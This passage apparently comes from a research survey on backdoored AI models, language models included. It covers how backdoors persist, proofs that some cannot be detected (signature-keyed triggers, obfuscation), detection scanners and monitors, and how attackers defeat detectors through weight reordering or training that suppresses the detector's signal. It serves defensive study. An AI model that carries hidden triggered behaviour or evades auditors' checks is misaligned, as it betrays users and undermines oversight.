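| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. In one variant of the test, the plain backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with only 100 test inputs, the increase may be due to chance.

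Zhan and colleagues measured the fall from 100% to 7% with one try per input, while Hu and colleagues allowed 32. A backdoor that works on 7% of tries at every prompt would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 90% of the time. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest. In both, an attacker who could set off the trigger repeatedly would still have a usable backdoor.

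Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor in their language-switching models weakened slowly, over thousands of steps, when they continued pre-training on clean text. The rate varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed in. They suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on this, because they can't measure how much of the backdoor is left. Deliberate attempts to remove an unknown backdoor have the same problem.

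### Do planted backdoors damage the model?

Hughes and colleagues object that many laboratory backdoors are too crude to tell us much about a serious attacker. Researchers often plant them with quick, cheap fine-tuning, and the models Hughes and colleagues made this way had obvious side effects. Scores on three common tests hardly moved, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, shifted by −7.5 to +10 points compared with models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak. Many random tokens, not just the planted trigger, could make them stop refusing requests. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such models.

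Some of the evidence on agents supports them. When Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, its score on a test of fixing real software bugs fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and later training did not restore it. A developer who ran that test would have rejected the model.

But a backdoor doesn't always damage a model's general performance. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained from scratch did as well as clean ones on general tests. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *Kerkoporta* shows that when there is damage, an attacker can repair some of it afterwards. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an account of the research in *Malice in Agentland*, reports that agents did better on normal tasks after they were backdoored, which could lead a developer to prefer them.

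So the objection counts against claims that anyone can easily plant a backdoor in a model that people will want to use, but it doesn't show that backdoors are easy to detect. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on crude backdoors will probably fail on better ones, whereas one that succeeds may only have detected the damage to the model. Their paper on the *ToxScreen* benchmark also says that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's situational awareness rather than on a few particular tokens, and their experiments did not cover such triggers. Tests on crude backdoors may also overstate how well later training removes backdoors, since the ones that Zhan and colleagues prepared more carefully lasted much longer.

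If a backdoor lowers a model's test scores, the drop is also detectable only by comparison with an undamaged version. Someone who suspects a republished copy can download the original and run the same tests on both. If the original developer planted the backdoor before the first release, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and a slightly lower score would just suggest a slightly weaker model.

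## Can a backdoor be proved undetectable?

Without an earlier version for comparison, an auditor has to look for a backdoor by examining the model alone. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model no practical test can detect a backdoor this way, unless common assumptions in cryptography are false. Their strongest theorems cover models far simpler than today's language models. Later researchers have tried to extend these theorems to larger networks, and others have looked for cases where a defence provably works.

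### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest developer runs a known training procedure and gets a clean model *M*. An attacker runs a secret variant of the procedure and gets a backdoored model *M*′, along with a key that activates the backdoor. An auditor's test, *D*, receives one of the two models and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

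|Pr[*D*(*M*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*M*′) = 1]|

is negligible. The first term is the chance that the test flags a clean model, which is its false positive rate. The second is the chance that it flags a backdoored one. Both take into account the random choices in the training and in the test itself.

The definition uses the difference because a test can catch every backdoor by flagging every model. Both probabilities are then 1, so the difference is 0. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has a difference of 0.85. No efficient test does noticeably better than guessing against an undetectable backdoor.

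"Efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a number *n*, the security parameter. The attacker can raise *n* to make the backdoor harder to find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. A difference is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other fraction of this form. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at *n* = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

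With black-box access, *D* can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs. With white-box access, *D* also receives the weights. White-box undetectability is therefore the stronger property, and the one that matters for a downloaded model. Neither version gives the auditor a trusted copy of the original weights to compare against.

The definition above is computational, so a test with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key. Statistical undetectability rules this out by requiring the honest and malicious procedures to produce nearly the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference any test could achieve, however long it ran, between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. If the distance is 0.01, no test can flag backdoored models more than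 one percentage point more often than clean ones.

### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

The trigger "periwinkle" works for anyone who types it, including an auditor who happens to try it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this weakness with digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but without the secret key it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

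The backdoored model contains the public key, and the planted behaviour appears only when the input includes a valid signature. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find such an input by testing.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. This goes further than the earlier calculation about random five-token strings, because no efficient way of choosing test inputs would work, even one that uses the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next.

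The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. An investigator who found an attack in a company's logs could rerun the input and watch the model misbehave, but could not work out which other inputs would have the same effect.

However, the theorem does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check there. Someone who read the weights might discover that the model has a backdoor, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

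Further training might not remove the signature check, because ordinary inputs contain no valid signatures and so the check doesn't affect the model's outputs on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but can't be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. This would be less useful to an attacker, because anyone who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that it wasn't learning.

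### Proofs that hold when the auditor has the weights

The white-box theorems in the 2022 paper cover networks with one hidden layer, which sits between the input and the final calculation. The hidden layer's weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the final calculation, which produces a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bank should approve a loan.

For one family of these networks, which use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding short distances between its points. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and base new encryption methods on that belief.

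For the other family, which uses a simpler function called ReLU, the proof relies on the planted clique conjecture. Under this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random web of connections from one with a hidden, modest-sized group whose members are all connected to each other.

In both cases, the attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who examines the weights, the training data and even those random numbers cannot detect the tampering. For these networks, publishing the training data would not be enough to rule out a backdoor.

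Later papers have pointed out weaknesses in these results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the ReLU case a test's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious problem with the lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model even better than the key holder's do, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker no special power.

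The backdoor is also replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can activate it on any other input. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the lattice-based version with standard scientific software, which shows that someone could plant this backdoor without specialised cryptographic tools. The paper's statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models, either in the weights or in the outputs. However, a few such tests cannot confirm a theorem about all efficient tests, and the paper does not try to reproduce the argument that links the backdoor to lattice problems.

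### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved a white-box result that holds for any training method if the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets.

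The proof needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of program obfuscation. If two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this under established assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

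The models without backdoors in this theorem are obfuscated too. If other developers released ordinary networks, an obfuscated one would stand out, and a cautious buyer could reject it without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability for deep networks without obfuscation, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random table of numbers that compresses *n* input values into *m*. The remaining layers must not turn small changes into very large ones, or the reverse. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of a digital image.

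The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is then roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed its input 10,000-fold, the distance would be around 0.01. That is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, but it limits how well any auditor could tell the two kinds of model apart, even with unlimited computing power.

The key holder gains a narrower ability than in the kettle example. For any input, they can produce a different one to which the model gives almost the same output, but they can't choose the output. If the usual lattice assumptions hold, nobody else can efficiently find pairs that match nearly as closely. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest developer could use the same ability to prove that it trained a model.

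Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, put backdoors in image classifiers of the kind people download, including ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. On a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They also tested three existing detectors on several sets of images. The average difference between the detectors' flagging rates for backdoored and clean models was 0.12, where guessing would give 0.

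The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a slight excess of variation along one hidden direction in random data, is hard. It compares the backdoored model with a version of the original classifier that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself.

Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process would produce this noisy version. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it still counts as clean because, under a mild condition, it gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector should not reject it. This argument is fair if the detector must never flag a harmless model. But a model library could reject all weights that show signs of added noise, and the proof does not rule out a test for those signs.

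Eggen and colleagues also planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. Any network that learns to tell cats from dogs has some internal direction that separates the two, and their method strengthens such a direction instead of adding an unfamiliar structure. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that an auditor who has no clean model for comparison cannot detect the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

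| Result | Models covered | Main assumption | Is undetectability proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Yes, for black-box access |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice or planted clique problems are hard | Yes, for white-box access |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Yes, for white-box access |
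| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the key holder's advantage | Yes, statistically, up to a small gap |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes, but only against a noisy reference model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | A conjecture about the weights | No, only tested against known defences |

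### What this means for a downloaded language model

None of the white-box proofs applies to a normal release of a large language model such as Kimi K3. Training adjusts all of the model's many layers, including the first, and its developer does not normally obfuscate it. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models, but they must also assume there is a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

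Eggen and colleagues also describe a 2024 result by Draguns and others that comes closer. It concerns backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even with full access to the weights, an auditor cannot efficiently find an input that activates these backdoors. The auditor might still be able to tell that the model has been altered, so the backdoors are not fully undetectable.

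No proof rules out an efficient test that would find every backdoor in an ordinary language model, but auditors don't have such a test, and they can interpret only a small part of what the weights do. In practice, the theory mainly shows the limits of testing with prompts. If an attacker can build a signature check into a model, using more test prompts or searching for them more cleverly will not reveal the hidden behaviour.

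Not every attacker can do this. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attackers who can only poison the training data, where the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels on the examples. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the rule cannot be too hard for that defender to learn.

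Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, both the attack and the defender's attempts to reconstruct the rule became more successful as the number of examples grew. With the harder rule, neither did better than chance.

This is of limited help to an auditor, who rarely has any labelled examples of triggers, let alone as many as the attacker used. The theorem covers working out the rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers in training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Creating a trigger that only the attacker can use would therefore be harder for an outsider who plants web pages than for a developer or republisher who can change the weights directly.

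The proofs also describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they don't establish how large a particular model would have to be for its backdoor to be undetectable to a particular auditor.

### When a defence provably works

One way around the problem is to check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a developer prove it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Their white-box backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. But producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The method also suits a customer who has already decided on the data and the procedure, while someone who downloads a finished model has usually left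 those decisions to the developer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a different task, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger at the moment the model receives it. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
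3. The attacker makes a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

The choice in the second step has to be random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one, and no defence could work.

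For a defender with unlimited computing time, the chance of error is roughly proportional to *ε* multiplied by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

The defence trains many new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and has them vote on the input. Since *f*\* rarely differs from *f*, most samples contain no corrupted outputs, and the vote usually matches *f*'s output. If the suspect function's output differs from the vote, the defender rejects the input. The defence works best against very rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing.

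The general version of the method is impractical because it takes exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they found a defence that takes about as long as running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. The defence counts the questions on the path to the answer, since an unusually long path suggests a planted exception.

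Christiano and colleagues also proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, a class that includes almost any practical computation. Neural networks can represent these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every possible network either. One might still exist for networks produced by ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying whether defenders would do better if they knew more about how the function was made, information that most open-weight releases leave out.

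A defender may be able to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this approach to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024). They start with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To add 40 and 25 safely, a user picks a random number, say 17, and uses the program to compute 40 + 17, then 25 − 17, then the sum of the two results. The answer is still 65, but the program never receives the pair 40 and 25, which someone may have sabotaged. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

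Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors, even undetectable ones, in some machine-learning models using only black-box access. The methods require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear relationship between inputs and outputs. For linear relationships, the method queries the model at random points on a line through the input and calculates the answer from the results. Errors grow with the number of input values, although the number of queries does not. With 100 input values, the basic method needs a model that is usually 2,000 times more accurate than the final answer has to be.

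The guarantee depends on knowing the pattern that correct answers follow. Nobody has found a pattern in language that would let a user send several random prompts instead of asking for a kettle recommendation, then calculate the right recommendation from the replies. Goldwasser and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real systems.

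## How well do today's detection methods work?

No such guarantee exists for language models yet, so auditors rely on methods that miss some backdoors. In published tests, the best methods find most of the backdoors that researchers plant in small models by ordinary means. They do much worse when the trigger is unusual or the attacker knows how the method works.

Some methods use only the weight files. Others also require the auditor to run the model, know which behaviour to look for, or compare it with a clean version of the model it came from.

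### Reading the weights alone

An auditor who doesn't want to run an untrusted model can train a classifier on weight files. The auditor collects many models, some with planted backdoors and some without, computes the same statistics from each model's weights, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then scores the suspect model.

Researchers often summarise such scores with the AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews classifiers for adapters, small files of changes that users apply to a base model. Some have reached an AUC of 1.00, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The approach also works less well on larger models, with the AUC falling from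 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models.

These classifiers give only a verdict. They don't name a trigger that the auditor could type in to check it.

### Running the model

The scanner described earlier, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs no collection of other models, but it has to run the suspect. It works in four steps:

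1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, which tends to bring out memorised text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few prompts and scores it on three signals.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

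The score for a candidate *x* is an average over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

A low score is suspicious. *A* is attention, the weight the model gives the string when processing the rest of the prompt. *H* is entropy, the randomness of the next token. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the prompt contains the string. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each signal counts, and the researchers used slightly different values for the two behaviours they studied.

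Researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all but two of which they had made themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. When it failed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

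The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false positives are rare. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, which probably made the backdoors easy to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the idea on a different kind of backdoor, the Harry Potter one, and as mentioned earlier, only one of the 512 generated texts was relevant. That backdoor responds to an obsessive tone, so there may be no recurring string to find. But the test was weaker than a full scan because it used only one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens.

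Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their own models. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Another method takes fewer resources and doesn't need the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) send the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, then send each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text drifts from coffee towards whatever the model was fine-tuned on, which may include the trigger.

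They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and found backdoors in five. Only 19.2% of the 120 conversations set off a backdoor, but an auditor can start as many as they like. If each conversation had an independent 19.2% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The chance of success differs between models, since all 20 conversations with the sixth model failed. Still, the method did far better than sending the same prompt repeatedly, which worked for one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

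Of the conversations the method flagged, 92.0% had triggered a backdoor. Stopping after four steps avoided both false positives and still detected the backdoors in all five models. However, these backdoors produced explicit malicious strings that a keyword search could recognise, which it could not do for a subtler output such as a kettle recommendation.

### Knowing the suspected behaviour

Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. For example, an auditor who fears that some word makes the model stop refusing harmful requests can try different words. *ToxScreen* tested about 24,000 tokens this way, attaching each one to about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

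The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one combination where it ranked first, 97% of the random tokens also worked, so the ranking meant little. In another combination, it ranked 345th because so many other tokens did better. The researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list. A real auditor could ensure this for a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but not for a longer phrase.

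Gradient-based searches build a string instead of choosing one from a list. They start with a few arbitrary tokens, calculate which replacements would make the suspected behaviour more likely, test the most promising ones, and repeat. In *ToxScreen*, these searches found strings that jailbroke the models but never the planted trigger. Khilar reports that in an earlier public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in one model, about as many as randomly sampling sentences did.

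A jailbreak and a trigger can have the same effect on the output, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. Let *B*(*θ*, *x*) be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, given weights *θ* and input *x*. They calculated the curvature

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

which describes how a small change in the input alters the signal's dependence on the weights. They then compared the size of *M* with and without a candidate string *c*:

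*ρ*(*c*) = size of *M* with *c* / size of *M* without *c*

When a model refuses a request normally, *M* is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes *M* much smaller. Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio of 0.8 or less, while most strings that merely jailbroke the model had a higher ratio.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two gradient-based searches never recovered it. The comparison somewhat favours the scan, because the scan chooses from a vocabulary while the searches have to assemble a string.

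Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to list, but they can be less exact. When Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger based on one American president, the names of two others also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028, from the model's internals. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew the planted behaviour in advance.

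### Comparing a model with its base

If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference to monitor a model while people are using it:

1. In each layer, take the two tables of weights that write the layer's results into the model's running calculation, and compute Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base).
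2. Split the difference into simple pieces, largest first: Δ*W* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … Each *u* is a direction in the activations that the fine-tuning taught the layer to write. Keep the 20 largest from each table.
3. Run ordinary requests and record how closely the activations usually line up with each direction.
4. Flag any later request that falls outside the usual range.

Across nine combinations of trigger and training method, the monitor flagged 56% to 100% of triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1.04%. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms. The method can also remove the flagged direction from the activations after an alarm, which pushes the model back towards its normal behaviour.

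Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

Another type of monitor, a probe, needs no base model. Researchers build one by recording how activations differ between contrasting sentences, then check which kind of sentence a new input's activations more closely resemble. Matsuoka recounts that probes built from generic sentences, with no knowledge of the trigger, detected with an AUC above 0.99 when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. On another backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan's probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

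A monitor may detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that could give an auditor a clue earlier. These methods turn the difference between a suspect model and its base model into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, which produced six models. They also trained a second version of each that gave no sign of the planted behaviour in its ordinary answers, for a total of 12. The best method compared weights, and in 11 of the 12 models it ranked a word naming the behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words. For one of the backdoors, the table shows the highest rank that the best version of each method gave to any whale-related word.

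| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

An attacker can defeat weight comparison by reordering a model's internal units. This doesn't affect the model's answers, but it makes the weights differ so much from the original's that the backdoor's contribution is hidden. Comparisons of activations and outputs still worked in that case. No method worked against both evasions, so an auditor would have to use at least two.

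An auditor would find these rankings less useful than the researchers did, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who saw "whale" at the top of a list next to "the" and "for" might overlook it. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, the methods ranked words such as "illegal" and "harmful" highly in the controls too. These words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but they were not evidence of a trigger.

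Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For each token *k*, it measures how strongly the change in weights acts on that token's internal representation *x*(*k*):

*r*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

On its own, this number is nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar also fine-tuned several clean models and used them to calculate a normal mean *μ*(*k*) and spread *s*(*k*) for each token:

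*z*(*k*) = (*r*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

The method reports the token with the highest *z*, excluding punctuation and short fragments. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 separately trained models with ordinary backdoors, without running the models. These were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models, and the study included none above half a billion parameters.

All these comparisons assume that the base is clean. Suppose the original developer had already planted the Alder backdoor, which contributes *P* to the weights, and a second company's fine-tuning contributes *F*. If *C* stands for everything else, then

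Δ*W* = (*C* + *P* + *F*) − (*C* + *P*) = *F*

The auditor can find out what the second company changed by comparing the two models, but the comparison would miss the backdoor because both models recommend Alder kettles when the prompt contains "periwinkle".

### Changed conditions and attackers who adapt

A detector's score also depends on how researchers planted the test backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jun Yan and others cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that detection is highly sensitive to how intensively the attacker poisoned the model. A good score on backdoors planted with one standard method may therefore be a poor guide to how well the detector finds the same backdoors planted with another.

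Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, and both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT searches for the planted output. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how easily the model picks it up, since models that already have a backdoor tend to do so more easily. Hasan and Hossain give the published average AUC as 0.98 for BAIT and nearly 1.00 for ICLScan. The table shows the share of backdoored models each scanner detected.

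| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact sentence the backdoor would produce, and it still missed more than half of the models in three of the four families. However, they had an interest in their own scanner doing well, and a detection rate measures something different from an AUC.

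Detectors can also mistake clean models for backdoored ones. Khilar's method did this with two of six clean models when their developer had used a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step of training. Rescaling the differences fixed this. An auditor usually doesn't know what learning rate the developer used, so a detector has to work across different rates.

Ordinary variation is easier to handle than an attacker who knows how the method works. Khilar acted as such an attacker and found two ways to defeat the method. When Khilar kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. When Khilar trained the model to suppress the signal that the method measures, the method recovered neither of two triggers, although it had found both without the suppression. In the second case, the backdoor still worked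 every time and the model was just as accurate on normal questions.

In every model trained to suppress the signal, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, and only the combined ranking had changed. A tool that reported ten candidates instead of one would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false positives that would produce.

Training a model to hide a backdoor can weaken the backdoor or make the model less capable. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. Leaving aside the eight-billion-parameter models, a backdoor that made answers negative still worked, appearing on about 68% of triggered inputs and 3% of others. But a backdoor that switched off refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the concealment.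 The eight-billion-parameter models lost both the backdoor and much of their general ability.

Published detection rates are hard to apply to a serious attacker. They were measured on backdoors whose planters mostly weren't trying to avoid the detector, while a serious attacker can download an open scanner and keep adjusting a model until it passes.

### What a positive result means

Even a scanner with good scores can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 models in a library of 10,000 have backdoors, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 200 clean ones.

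| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
| All models | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged models, about 4%, have a backdoor. The scan is still useful because it narrows 10,000 models down to 209, and a flagged model is 43 times as likely to have a backdoor as one picked at random. But a library that deleted every flagged model would remove about 22 harmless models for each one with a backdoor.

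For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, but Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13. Nobody knows how many models in public libraries are backdoored. If one in 10,000 were backdoored, instead of ten, fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be correct.

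If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, it would cut the 209 flagged models to about 12, including 8 with real backdoors. Two scanners that look for similar signals would probably make many of the same mistakes. A scanner that names a possible trigger helps more, because the auditor can test that trigger on the model. The auditor still has to decide whether the resulting behavior is malicious or a harmless quirk.

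One of the 9,791 models that passed has a backdoor the scanner missed, so passing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. This estimate holds only if real backdoors resemble the ones in the scanner's tests. A backdoored model trained to evade the scanner would pass far more often.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Because so many detection results are uncertain, a user might prefer to treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it contains. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes part of the network in the hope that a backdoor occupies a small area while general skills are spread out.

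Deleting parts of the model partly worked against backdoors that switched off refusals. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another, cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of the other main components cut it to about 7%. In both cases the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, which few users would accept.

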